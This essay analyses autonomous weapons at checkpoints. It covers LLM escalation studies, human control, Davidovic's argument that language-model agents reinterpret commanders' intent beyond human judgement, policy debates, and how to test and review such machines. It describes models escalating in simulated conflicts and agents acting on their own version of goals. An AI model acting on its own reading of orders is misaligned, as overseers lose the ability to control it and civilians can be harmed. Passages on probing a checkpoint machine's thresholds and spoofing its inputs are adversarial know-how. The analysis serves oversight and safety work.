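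Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that simple changes can make a model less aggressive. They had a version of Mistral-7B play eight nations over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each change. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
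|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Make the model write about balancing goals and risks before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the model's choice of words much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Make the model write about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The pattern resembles Martins's complaint about soldiers. Giving the model a text about escalation made little difference compared with having it work through de-escalation before each move. The parallel is loose, because the second instruction also told the model to favor de-escalation. Even with that instruction, the model still escalated, and its score reached 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 without any change. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

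Both studies simulate states making decisions over days, and neither includes an encounter with an individual, so they can't show how often a model would misjudge a driver. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Fixed rules, learned behaviour and mixtures

An army can build its checkpoint machine in three broad ways.

| Design | What it handles well | How it fails | How the failure shows |
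|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Conditions that someone foresaw and a sensor can measure, such as a car's speed | It applies a rule to a case that the rule's author never imagined | It makes the same mistake whenever the inputs are the same, so engineers can reproduce it and find the line of code |
| Learned behaviour | Varied scenes and loosely worded reports | It misjudges a case unlike its training examples, or occasionally ignores a restraint | Mistakes look irregular, and similar cars may get different responses for no visible reason |
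| A mixture, in which a learned part describes the scene and fixed rules limit the response | Varied scenes, within firm limits | The learned part gives a wrong description, and the rules work correctly on it | The log looks compliant until someone compares it with what happened on the road |

Combining a learned component with explicit rules is the most promising design, but its failures are the easiest to miss. If the learned component wrongly detects hostile intent, the log will record a threat, a warning and an authorised shot. An investigator who read only the log would see that the machine had followed its rules, but not that the threat wasn't real.

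A mixture also needs fixed limits that the learned part can't override. Solanki and colleagues' system has some fixed parts, such as the format of its commands, but the language model receives its rules of engagement only as text, and another instance of that model decides whether the plan complies. Ordinary code outside the model could enforce the most important limits, for example by rejecting any command to fire that a person hasn't approved. Limits built into the hardware are safer still. One of the 30 rules restricts drones to observation, and leaving weapons off those drones would prevent them from firing whatever the model writes.

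The designer could go further and let the learned part's output count only against firing. Suppose a microphone picks up screaming from the speeding car and the learned part reports a possible medical emergency. A fixed rule could then keep the gun locked and call a person. If the learned part missed the screaming, the machine would be no more dangerous than it was without a microphone. But an attacker who found out about the rule could keep the gun locked by playing a recording of a woman in labour.

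## Keeping a person responsible for the decision

A rule that locks the gun and calls a person helps only if the person answers in time and can add information the machine doesn't have. Both conditions are hard to meet at a checkpoint. Armies have several ways of putting a person in charge of a weapon, which differ mainly in when that person has to exercise judgment.

### Three forms of control

A person can approve each use of force. Ukraine's defence ministry says that an operator of its new interceptor drones selects the incoming aircraft and gives the order, and the drone then completes the interception by itself.

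A person can also supervise a machine that acts unless he stops it. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of missile defences on warships. The crew oversee the system but don't approve each shot, according to *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, HeadTopics' version of his interview with AFP.

Finally, a person can set limits on place, time and target in advance and let the weapon operate on its own within them, with landmines as the crudest example.

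Soldiers often call these arrangements human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Outlook India points out that the phrases are not agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on whether an operator can step in before the weapon fires.

| Form of control | What the person needs to know | When he must decide | If he doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each use of force | What this driver is doing, and why | While the car approaches | The gun stays locked |
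| Supervises and can stop it | The same | While the car approaches | The gun fires |
| Sets limits in advance | What traffic to expect and how the machine behaves | Hours or days earlier | Nobody asks him |

A person supervising an agent needs as long to see that a shot would be wrong as a person approving its shots needs to see that one would be right. If he is late, a supervised agent fires, whereas one that needs approval holds its fire. This difference matters a great deal at a checkpoint, where he will often be late.

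Suppose the machine warns a driver as he crosses the trigger line, and the operator must decide while the car is still 30 m from the barrier. As before, 3 seconds pass before anyone can see whether the car is slowing. If the operator needs 4 seconds to judge, and the video link and the gun take 1 second, the total is 8 seconds, provided he was already watching this road.

| Speed of the car | Distance covered in 8 seconds | Where the line must be |
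|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 67 m | 97 m out |
| 50 km/h | 111 m | 141 m out |
| 80 km/h | 178 m | 208 m out |

The original line at 100 m therefore leaves time for a human decision only if concrete blocks keep the cars to about 30 km/h. Both approval and supervision need this distance.

The commander can spend all morning setting limits in advance, and they take none of his time once the car appears. He might allow the gun to fire only during a curfew, and only at vehicles that have broken through the outer barrier. But a lost driver can break through that barrier at the same speed as a bomber. Gisel also warns that a fighter may surrender or be wounded after someone has activated the weapon, and that the weapon may not detect this. It may also fail to detect that the driver at the barrier has stopped and raised his hands.

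The warship is different because the missiles fired at it have recognisable signatures, and it is usually far from civilians. Gisel thought the risks in that setting were relatively limited. On a public road, nothing has a signature that only an attacker would produce.

### Leaving the warnings to the machine and force to a person

The legal standards, the time available and the missing inputs all support letting the machine warn, wait and withdraw by itself, while a person decides on any use of force, including disabling fire.

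The line between a warning and force needs care. A gate that closes while the driver can still stop is close to a warning, but a spike strip that springs up under a moving car is force, so under this division a person has to order it.

The first difficulty is that the operator can lose the connection to the robot, because radio links fail and an enemy can jam them. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. At a checkpoint, the robot stands perhaps 150 m from the barrier, so the operator can use a cable instead.

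If the cable fails too, the machine should keep warning the driver, keep its gun locked and wake the guards with its siren. Whoever is at the barrier with a rifle then decides. Under the earlier assumptions, a million cars include about 94 attackers and 2,000 harmless drivers who look suspicious and ignore a warning. If the machine instead decided for itself whenever the link was down, and the link was down 1% of the time at random, it would decide alone about roughly 1 of those attackers and 20 of those harmless drivers.

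An attacker who jams the link, however, can time it to his arrival, so a link that drops just as a car speeds up is some evidence of an attack. But a machine that treated it as evidence would be easy to exploit, because anyone who wanted the army to kill a family could jam the link as the family drove up.

The harder case is an attack on people the machine protects. For example, two guards might be asleep in the hut with the link down when a car breaks through the barrier. Under this division of labor, the car gets through if nobody is awake to shoot. American doctrine obliges a commander to defend his unit, so he can't simply accept this. He can keep one guard awake, build a wall, or put the hut well away from the road. He can also let the machine act alone against objects with nobody in them, such as a small drone or a mortar shell, provided the debris won't fall on anyone.

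These measures reduce the risk to the guards but don't remove it. A commander who still finds the risk too high would probably do better to close the road at night than to let the gun fire without a person's decision.

### How approval becomes empty

A person can approve every strike without making a real decision about any of them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender, often checking only that the target was a man. The Israeli military maintains that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike, as Outlook India reports. Israel also denies accusations that it knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the use of Lavender, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s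 Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

If the report is accurate, the officers chose to hurry. They were working on planned targets and nobody was driving at them, so they could have taken an hour over each name. At the checkpoint, there would rarely be even 20 seconds to decide, since a car at 80 km/h covers 444 m in that time.

More time would not have helped much if the officers had nothing else to look at. In the American strike on the school in Minab, according to War on the Rocks, an algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from outdated data, and the people overseeing it did not catch the error. A reviewer who sees only the machine's data can check the calculations but can't find out that the building is now a school. An operator at a checkpoint is better placed because he can look at the car.

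The person responsible may still trust the machine over his own eyes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, they often missed it, while students without the aid did better. When it gave wrong advice, many followed it even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In another experiment, people followed a robot through artificial smoke after seeing it fail. Neither experiment involved soldiers or a decision to shoot, so they show that people sometimes defer to machines, but not how common this would be at a barrier.

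The number of cases can also produce the opposite habit, refusing by default. Suppose one operator serves ten checkpoints with 2,000 cars a day each. On the earlier figures, about 42 drivers a day would look suspicious and ignore a warning, and about 2 of them would be attackers. After a week of refusing to fire 40 times a day, he may refuse the next request without really looking, which protects harmless drivers but endangers the guards. Whether he approves or refuses out of habit, the outcome no longer depends on his judgement.

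A designer can make both habits less likely by showing the operator the live picture before the machine's recommendation, and by giving him only one road to watch. The designer can also connect him to someone at the barrier who may know the driver. These measures don't give the operator more time to decide, because that still depends on the length of the road.

### When software reinterprets the orders

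Setting limits in advance works only if the machine follows them as the commander intended. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on language models may not do so. Such an agent takes a goal in plain English, plans the steps, carries them out using other software and sensors, and repeats this until it judges the goal achieved.

She writes about software that merges reports from many sensors and helps to manage a battle. She bases her account on Anduril's command system, Lattice, but says no public evidence shows that it has a language model at its core. She has stronger evidence that armies want such agents. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy called for agents to support work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders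 direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Davidovic identifies four features that make the agents useful, and argues that each one also takes a decision away from people.

- **Initiative.** The agent decides when it has enough information and when to ask a person. Even if a programmer writes a rule about when to ask, the language model interprets the rule.
- **Interpretation.** It decides what a vague report or order means, in a way that people find hard to trace.
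- **Goal-directedness.** It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it works from its own version of his intent.
- **Dynamic memory.** It uses what it has seen before, so it may treat two situations differently when they look identical to an observer.

Suppose a checkpoint commander tells an agent to "keep the road safe and don't upset the funeral". The agent might set itself the goal of clearing the road before the procession arrives. Then it recalls that a white van appeared before yesterday's attack, so it starts warning drivers of white vans sooner and reporting the vans as more suspicious. Each step is defensible, but if a guard then shoots a mourner in a white van, the commander's order explains very little of what happened.

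Davidovic's test is whether human judgement is part of the ordinary explanation of why an outcome occurred. If it isn't, she argues, the person's presence no longer serves the purposes states demanded it for, such as safety and responsibility.

She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that this is too far removed from the outcome, because the agent changes its plan as it goes. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She argues that the agent does too much too quickly for that, so another AI system would have to watch it, and people would then be judging the second system's reports.

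The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left his alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the mistake came from the officer's choice of evidence.

This is convincing about an officer who sees only what the agent has selected, but less so about an operator who can watch the car himself, because what he sees is part of the explanation. Commanders have also always depended on subordinates who interpret orders, sometimes badly. A commander can ask a sergeant what he understood and punish him for ignoring it, which he can't usefully do with an agent. But Davidovic still needs to show that the agent's interpretations are worse or harder to correct than a sergeant's, and her examples are mostly hypothetical.

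She thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. She recommends new methods of testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and some controls that no language model interprets. A lock on the gun that only a person can release would be such a control. She also warns against relying on human approval where it can't work, since doing so may distract governments from measures that would work.

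### Who answers for a wrongful shooting

When a soldier shoots a harmless driver, investigators ask what he believed and whether his belief was reasonable. If an operator approved the shot, they can ask him the same questions, and also what information the machine gave him. If a gun fired by itself within limits that a commander had set, nobody had any belief about that driver. Investigators then have to ask whether the commander should have placed the gun there.

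Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that there might be nobody to hold responsible for what a machine does. The programmer may have warned the army about the machine's limits, the commander couldn't predict what it would do, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Davidovic reaches a similar conclusion about language-model agents, whose opacity makes it much harder, perhaps impossible, to say who is responsible.

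Governments usually reply that responsibility stays with people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) refers to an unbroken chain of command and accountability, and holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for protecting civil liberties when they use AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive also requires "appropriate care" from those who authorise or operate autonomous weapons. These policies settle who has the duty, but they don't establish that the person could have prevented a particular mistake, which matters for blaming them fairly.

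Responsibility depends largely on whether the failure was foreseeable. If tests showed that the machine mistakes frightened drivers for attackers and a commander posted it on a busy road anyway, the commander is largely responsible. If the developer hid the tests, the developer bears more of the responsibility. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, there may be no individual to blame. The state can still owe the victim's family an explanation and compensation, as it can when a soldier makes an honest mistake.

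The memorandum may also shift responsibility from developers to the army. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a company from switching off a weapon during a battle. But if the company discovers a dangerous fault, it can't withdraw the weapon on its own, so the army must act once it learns of the fault.

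The opposite danger is blaming someone who had little control. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. An operator with 2.5 seconds to stop a gun could easily become one, because his name is in the log and the officer who approved the road layout and the engineer who chose the alarm threshold are much harder to identify.

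People are also held responsible less often in practice than this debate sometimes implies. Neither the soldier who killed Nicola Calipari nor anyone else was disciplined. Deaths for which nobody answers already happen without machines, but machines can make them more common and give everyone involved a better excuse.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The July 2026 strike on the petrol station is the best-known evidence that weapons that choose their own targets are already killing civilians. In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to recognising images. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* reports that the drone also had no components for remote piloting, which would mean nobody could have stopped it once it was in the air.

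Accounts differ on how much people decided. *War on the Rocks* calls the drone fully autonomous and says the attack was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. That overstates the drone's autonomy if, as *The New York Times* reported, operators sent it towards the station and left only the choice of precise target to the software.

The wreckage can show what the drone was able to do, but it is weaker evidence of what its operators intended. They may have wanted to hit the station, in which case the software only picked the point of impact. A missing radio link also wouldn't prove that the software selected the target, since operators can load a fixed target before launch. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that such weapons are in use than of how often they select the wrong target.

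### American and British policy

American policy has never clearly required a person to approve each shot. In 2021 an army colonel responsible for defences against drones said that it did, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong about the 2012 directive then in force. The 2023 version calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force and requires reviews of some weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems.

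In June 2026 the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until the end of September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security still treated the update as pending in late July. The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. It doesn't require this to be possible before the weapon fires.

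The targeting doctrine revised that April goes further. It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is describing a possible future.

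Britain's policy on human control of weapons is looser than it sounds. In 2023 a former minister asked the government to promise that weapons would always be under direct human control. The defence minister James Cartlidge instead promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to News' *UK minister* (2023). He added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. A government could probably argue that, in some contexts, setting a weapon's limits in advance counts as appropriate involvement.

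By June 2026 British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, quotes one as saying that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested exceptional circumstances might require removing the human. It connects these remarks with a review the defence ministry began in February. But the summary of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) is about cheaper and simpler regulation, and doesn't mention who chooses targets.

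The British government has not announced a change. In a later answer to Parliament, defence minister Luke Pollard repeated the 2023 wording and said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on force, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

The officials' argument about adversaries is much stronger for a drone whose communications are being jammed than for a checkpoint. An army may need to match an enemy's speed in battle, but not when deciding whether a commuter is lost.

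### The Geneva talks

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Gisel bases the ban on weapons that target people partly on dignity, arguing that they reduce people to data. He also expects terrorists and repressive governments to use these weapons if states build them.

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Davidovic quotes a December 2025 draft text, which says that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is needed for these weapons to comply with international law. In September 2026 states agreed on basic elements for defining them, according to Outlook India. This is progress, but it doesn't settle what anyone may do with the weapons.

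The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year, and in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Britain, which had previously considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus.

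The work so far doesn't fit the case of the car at dusk well. The draft wording refers to distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, which are rules for the conduct of hostilities. The experts' task is to consider how humanitarian law applies, which excludes policing, so their work doesn't support the human-rights rule that a person must decide on force. The White House memorandum doesn't mention policing or graduated force either.

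The Geneva text could still include graduated force under the duty to take precautions. Many of the experts who discussed the checkpoint in 2012 already treated a warning as a way to verify a target. An instrument that set rules for cases where the target is in doubt could therefore require an autonomous weapon to give a warning, pause and wait for a human to answer.

The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people also needs precise wording. If a sentry gun's target profile were only "vehicle, above 60 km/h, past the second barrier", its manufacturer could claim that it targets cars rather than people.

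## Testing the system and reviewing its mistakes

Whatever wording the states agree on, an army that buys a machine for its checkpoints needs to test how it behaves before using it there. This is harder than testing most weapons because the right response to almost every car is to do nothing. If 1 car in 10,000 carries an attacker, a machine that never acted would be correct 99.99% of the time while missing every attacker. A useful test therefore has to concentrate on the rare attackers and on the harmless drivers who look like them.

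### Encounters that differ in one detail

Testers can build pairs of encounters that are identical except for one detail. In some pairs the detail should change the agent's response, and in others it should make no difference.

| What changes | Should the response change? | What testers should look for |
|---|---|---|
| The driver holds a pistol instead of a phone | Yes | An immediate alert to a person |
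| The driver is deaf | Yes | A switch to lights or a barrier after a spoken order fails |
| A child is at the wheel | Yes | More time to stop, and a message telling the operator why |
| The driver has darker skin | No | The same step at the same moment |
| The driver wears a robe instead of a suit | No | The same step at the same moment |

A camera cannot detect that a driver is deaf, so the deaf-driver pair tests only whether the machine changes its warning when the first one fails. The dress pairs should use only civilian clothes, because a military uniform is real evidence of a person's status.

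Paired tests are especially useful for finding bias. Suppose the machine flags 1% of lighter-skinned drivers and 2% of darker-skinned ones. In ordinary traffic, testers would need about 2,300 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they instead show the machine the same approach twice and change only the driver's skin color, a single changed response is reason to investigate. They should repeat these pairs at dusk, when a camera may record less detail of a dark hand than of a pale one.

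Real incidents are a good source of paired test cases. An American officer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that a small child in Afghanistan once pointed a black water gun at him. He raised his weapon, then backed off. Later, in Iraq, a boy of about ten pointed a loaded AK-47 at one of his squad leaders, who pushed the barrel aside. A machine that was very good at telling toys from rifles would handle the first case well but might shoot the boy in Iraq.

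The background in test footage matters too. Before going to Iraq in 2007, Sergeant Graham Phillips trained in Germany to find bombs by looking for strange objects beside the road. But Iraqi roads were full of rubbish, and on patrol he saw a child carry a box of it into the middle of the street, which in training would have counted as planting a bomb. Testers who film their encounters on a clean army range will repeat the mistake of leaving out the rubbish.

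### Four separate scores

Each kind of failure needs its own score, because a machine can do perfectly on any one of them and still be useless.

| Score | What it counts | How a useless machine could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful force | Force used or recommended against harmless people | It never fires |
| Missed attacks | Attackers who get through without an alert | It raises an alert for every car |
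| Steps skipped | Steps left out although there was time for them | It runs through every step faster than anyone can obey |
| Needless delay | Time that harmless drivers lose, or that passes before a needed alert | It waves everyone through |

Adding the scores together would hide the failures that matter most. An update that saves each of 2,000 drivers ten seconds a day saves more than five hours a day in total, and if the weights are badly chosen, that saving could count for more than a death.

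The third score measures whether the machine followed its rules, which is a poor substitute for the first score. The gunner who shot at Nicola Calipari's car went through his steps in order. CNA gives a similar warning, citing an early study that found self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but didn't anticipate how badly people drive.

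Test planners can start from an existing list of risks. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a CNA study for the US Navy, lists 565 possible risks collected from nearly 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It sorts them into 13 groups, such as command and control, test adequacy and record-keeping, and words each risk as a question. A buyer can turn a question into a contract requirement. A commander can use the list before a mission, and if he doesn't like an answer, he must either reduce the risk or knowingly accept it.

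Stumborg and colleagues didn't rank the questions, because each question's importance depends on the mission. The number of times a risk came up would have been a misleading measure of its importance, since only two of the documents mentioned recognising a surrender.

The list is more useful as a reminder of what to ask than as a pass-fail test. Almost any system can sometimes tell benign intentions from hostile ones, so a "yes" to that question means little without an error rate and the test conditions. A "yes" to other questions should worry the buyer, such as whether the machine can detect that its operator is under too much stress and then make decisions without him.

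### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the machine has a chance p of wrongly shooting someone in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a wrongful shooting is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If n trials produce no wrongful shooting, the upper limit on the rate of wrongful shootings is 3/n, because any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 trials with no wrongful shooting. If one occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the army needs about 47,000 trials in total with no second one.

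How much safety a test demonstrates depends on what counts as a trial. If each harmless car counts as one, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 at a checkpoint with 2,000 cars a day would mean a wrongful shooting every five days on average. To show that there would be fewer than one a year, the army would need about 2.2 million trials without an error.

If every trial instead involves a harmless driver who looks suspicious and ignores a warning, the same 30,000 trials show much more. By the earlier base rates, about four such drivers a day reach a checkpoint that size, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one wrongful shooting in nearly seven years. A manufacturer who reports 30,000 clean trials should have to say which kind of trial they were.

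Staging 30,000 approaches on a real road, at five minutes each, would take more than 300 eight-hour days. Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how rarely they kill or injure people. Even under aggressive assumptions, existing fleets would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

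### Simulations, new towns and new software

A computer can simulate 30,000 approaches quickly, but the results may not be independent. If engineers make 100 small variations of each of 300 scenes, and the variations of a scene always succeed or fail together, they have only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious statistical claims for cases where one test result may depend on another.

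Simulated drivers also do only what a programmer has thought of. If none of them mistakes a checkpoint siren for an ambulance, the simulation can't show that real drivers do. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether anyone has checked the simulated data against real data. That check should come before anyone counts trials.

Even a good record on real roads loses some of its value when the army moves the machine to a new town, where people may drive faster or be used to different signals. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, reports that engineers often either keep all the old evidence or discard it, and proposes giving it partial weight. As a rough example, if the army counts 30,000 clean approaches in the first town at a tenth of their value, it starts in the second with the equivalent of 3,000 and can claim only a mistake rate below 1 in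 1,000. But someone has to choose the fraction, and the people who want to deploy the machine will prefer a larger one.

Changing the software causes a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that a self-driving car needs some road testing for each new version. Strong earlier evidence can reduce the amount. A checkpoint machine updated every month would never finish a 300-day trial on any single version, and a machine that learns on duty changes even without updates.

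Engineers can limit the effects of a software update by keeping the most important safeguard small and separate. If a simple lock stops the gun from firing without a person's approval, they can test that lock by itself and leave it unchanged when they update the camera software. They would still have to retest how well the new software advises the person.

### Opponents who study the machine

A test against ordinary drivers also leaves out people trying to make the machine fail. An attacker can find the warning line in one visit by noticing where he is when the siren starts. If the machine warns cars earlier above some speed between 30 and 90 km/h, he can find that speed to within 1 km/h in six visits by halving the range each time. Soldiers' reactions vary with who is on duty, but a machine may react the same way every evening, and so will every other machine with the same software.

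An attacker who knows what the machine treats as harmless can pose as it. The law of armed conflict forbids killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but that won't stop everyone. If the machine gives cars carrying children more time, an attacker may bring a child.

An attacker may also want to provoke a wrongful shooting. He could tell a family that the road is open, or pay a teenager to drive fast at the barrier, and film what happens. He can show the town the footage if the guards kill a civilian, and he learns how close a car can come if they don't fire. Requiring a person to approve every shot doesn't prevent this, because people can be provoked too.

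The army should hire a team to play the attacker over several weeks, and reward it for provoking the machine into wrongful force as well as for getting past it. The test should last that long because a single visit may look innocent. The machine could flag cars that return repeatedly at different speeds, but it would also flag commuters who drive faster when they are late.

Making the machine less predictable helps a little. It can vary the point at which it warns, as long as it only warns earlier than the fixed line, so that no driver gets less time. Concrete blocks are better because they still slow a driver who knows where they are.

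### Whether to publish the rules

Opponents and everyone else who uses the road will read anything the army publishes. On the earlier figures, a million cars included about 94 attackers and 2,000 harmless drivers who looked suspicious and ignored a warning. If radio announcements and leaflets halve the number of harmless drivers who do so, and half the attackers now obey the warning because they have read the leaflet, about 47 attackers and 1,000 harmless drivers remain. Attackers still make up just under 5% of the group, so an ignored warning is about as informative as before, and half as many harmless people are in danger.

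The other attackers have now stopped at the point given in the leaflet, so publishing that point is much riskier if a bomb there could reach the guards or other cars in the queue.

Secrecy does less to protect the warning line, which anyone can find by driving up to it, than the signs the machine uses to flag people, such as a van seen near an earlier attack. A driver may never find out that the machine flagged him. Those signs still need outside scrutiny, since a secret list could easily include a style of dress. A court or an inspector could review the list without publishing it.

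### Introducing the machine in stages

Armies can also limit the harm from a bad machine by giving it very little to do at first. The table sets out one sequence of stages, with a result that should stop each one.

| Stage | What the machine does | What the army measures | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | It watches unarmed, and nobody at the barrier sees its output | Its alerts against what guards and vehicle searches find | It treats people differently because of skin colour or civilian dress |
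| Recommendations | It recommends a step, which reviewers see after the guards have acted | Its advice against the choices of trained guards | It recommends deadly force against someone known to be harmless |
| Warnings only | It runs the siren, sign and loudspeaker | How soon drivers brake, and how many crash or speed up | Drivers respond worse than they do to the guards' own warnings |
| Decision on going further | Nothing new | All earlier results and any separate evidence about force | The evidence is missing or unclear |

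The first stage is quick, because 2,000 cars a day make 30,000 approaches in 15 days. These show what normal traffic looks like, but they are not 30,000 independent trials, because many will be by the same commuters.

In the second stage, the guards must choose before anyone sees the machine's advice, because otherwise they may simply follow it. Guards also make mistakes, so it is better to check the machine against the results of searches and against actors whose role is known. Actors are essential for measuring missed attacks, since a real attacker may not appear for months. By the same formula as before, a machine that catches all of 100 staged attackers could still be missing up to 3% of attackers like them.

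The first three stages produce no direct evidence about letting the machine fire by itself. CNA suggests that armies instead try lethal autonomy first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater, and then consider harder settings. Engineers would learn something about reliability, but a weapon's success at recognising submarines would not show how it would treat families in cars. At a checkpoint, an army could reasonably stop for good after the third stage.

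Before it starts, the army should write down which results would make it stop, and give the power to stop to someone whose career doesn't depend on the machine. Otherwise, after two years of work, engineers will probably treat the first wrongful recommendation as an "outlier", fix it and carry on. The fix creates a new version, and the count goes back to zero.

### Reviewing the shooting of a family

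Suppose an army reaches the third stage and then adds a gun that fires only when a remote operator approves. At dusk, a car approaches at 50 km/h. The operator approves a shot at the engine, and it kills the driver, whose wife and three children are in the car. There is no bomb. Investigators get this sequence from the machine's log.

| Time after crossing the line | Distance from the barrier | Event |
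|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | The car crosses the line at 50 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 96 m | The siren, lit sign and spoken order start |
| 3.3 s | 54 m | The machine records "no response to warning" and alerts the operator |
| 5.0 s | 31 m | The car starts to brake |
| 5.3 s | 27 m | The operator approves disabling fire |
| 5.8 s | 21 m | The gun fires, with the car down to 33 km/h |

The radar shows that the driver was already braking and, at that rate, would have stopped about 15 m short of the barrier. The operator couldn't see this because his video was half a second behind and still showed the car at full speed when he pressed the button.

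The investigators next look for the rule that led to the shot. The software allows the usual 3 seconds after a warning, including 2 for the driver to react, and then reports that he hasn't responded. The operator treated this as grounds to fire on an unidentified driver, although failing to respond to a siren doesn't establish an imminent threat to life.

The log doesn't show whether the driver could have understood the warning, so the reviewers drive a similar car along the road at the same hour, with the windows closed. They find that the low sun makes the sign unreadable. Then they interview the driver's widow. She says she and her husband heard a siren and thought an ambulance was behind them, so he looked in his mirror. That would explain why he braked about 3 seconds later than the designers expected.

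Several people could have prevented the shot, some much more easily than others. The operator had only 2 seconds to decide. An engineer could have added a rule that keeps the gun locked while the radar shows a car slowing hard. The commander had weeks to move the line but left it at 100 m, although by the earlier figures an operator needs it to be 141 m out for a car at 50 km/h. Legal responsibility is a separate question, but a review that examined only the operator's 2 seconds would leave the line, sign and siren unchanged for the next family.

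An attacker could exploit the engineer's rule by braking hard to keep the gun locked and then accelerating. Blocks in the road would make this much less useful.

### How armies lost lessons

A review like this can easily fail to happen or be forgotten, as the American record in Iraq and Afghanistan shows. Veterans told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that investigators had concentrated on whether the soldier honestly believed he faced hostile intent, and sometimes ended the investigation early if he did. A former UN official called hostile intent "a very convenient excuse". Such an investigation produces no information about the sign or the siren. Some soldiers also kept details from investigators because they feared punishment. An army lawyer said that soldiers cooperated more once they realised the purpose was to learn.

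Units then went home and took much of their knowledge with them. In a typical handover, a newcomer watched the person he was replacing for a week, then did the job for a week while that person watched him. The old unit then left. A Marine lawyer called the process informal because people passed on whatever they felt was most important. A soldier might well mention the road where bombs went off but forget the boy with the water gun, because nobody had died in that incident.

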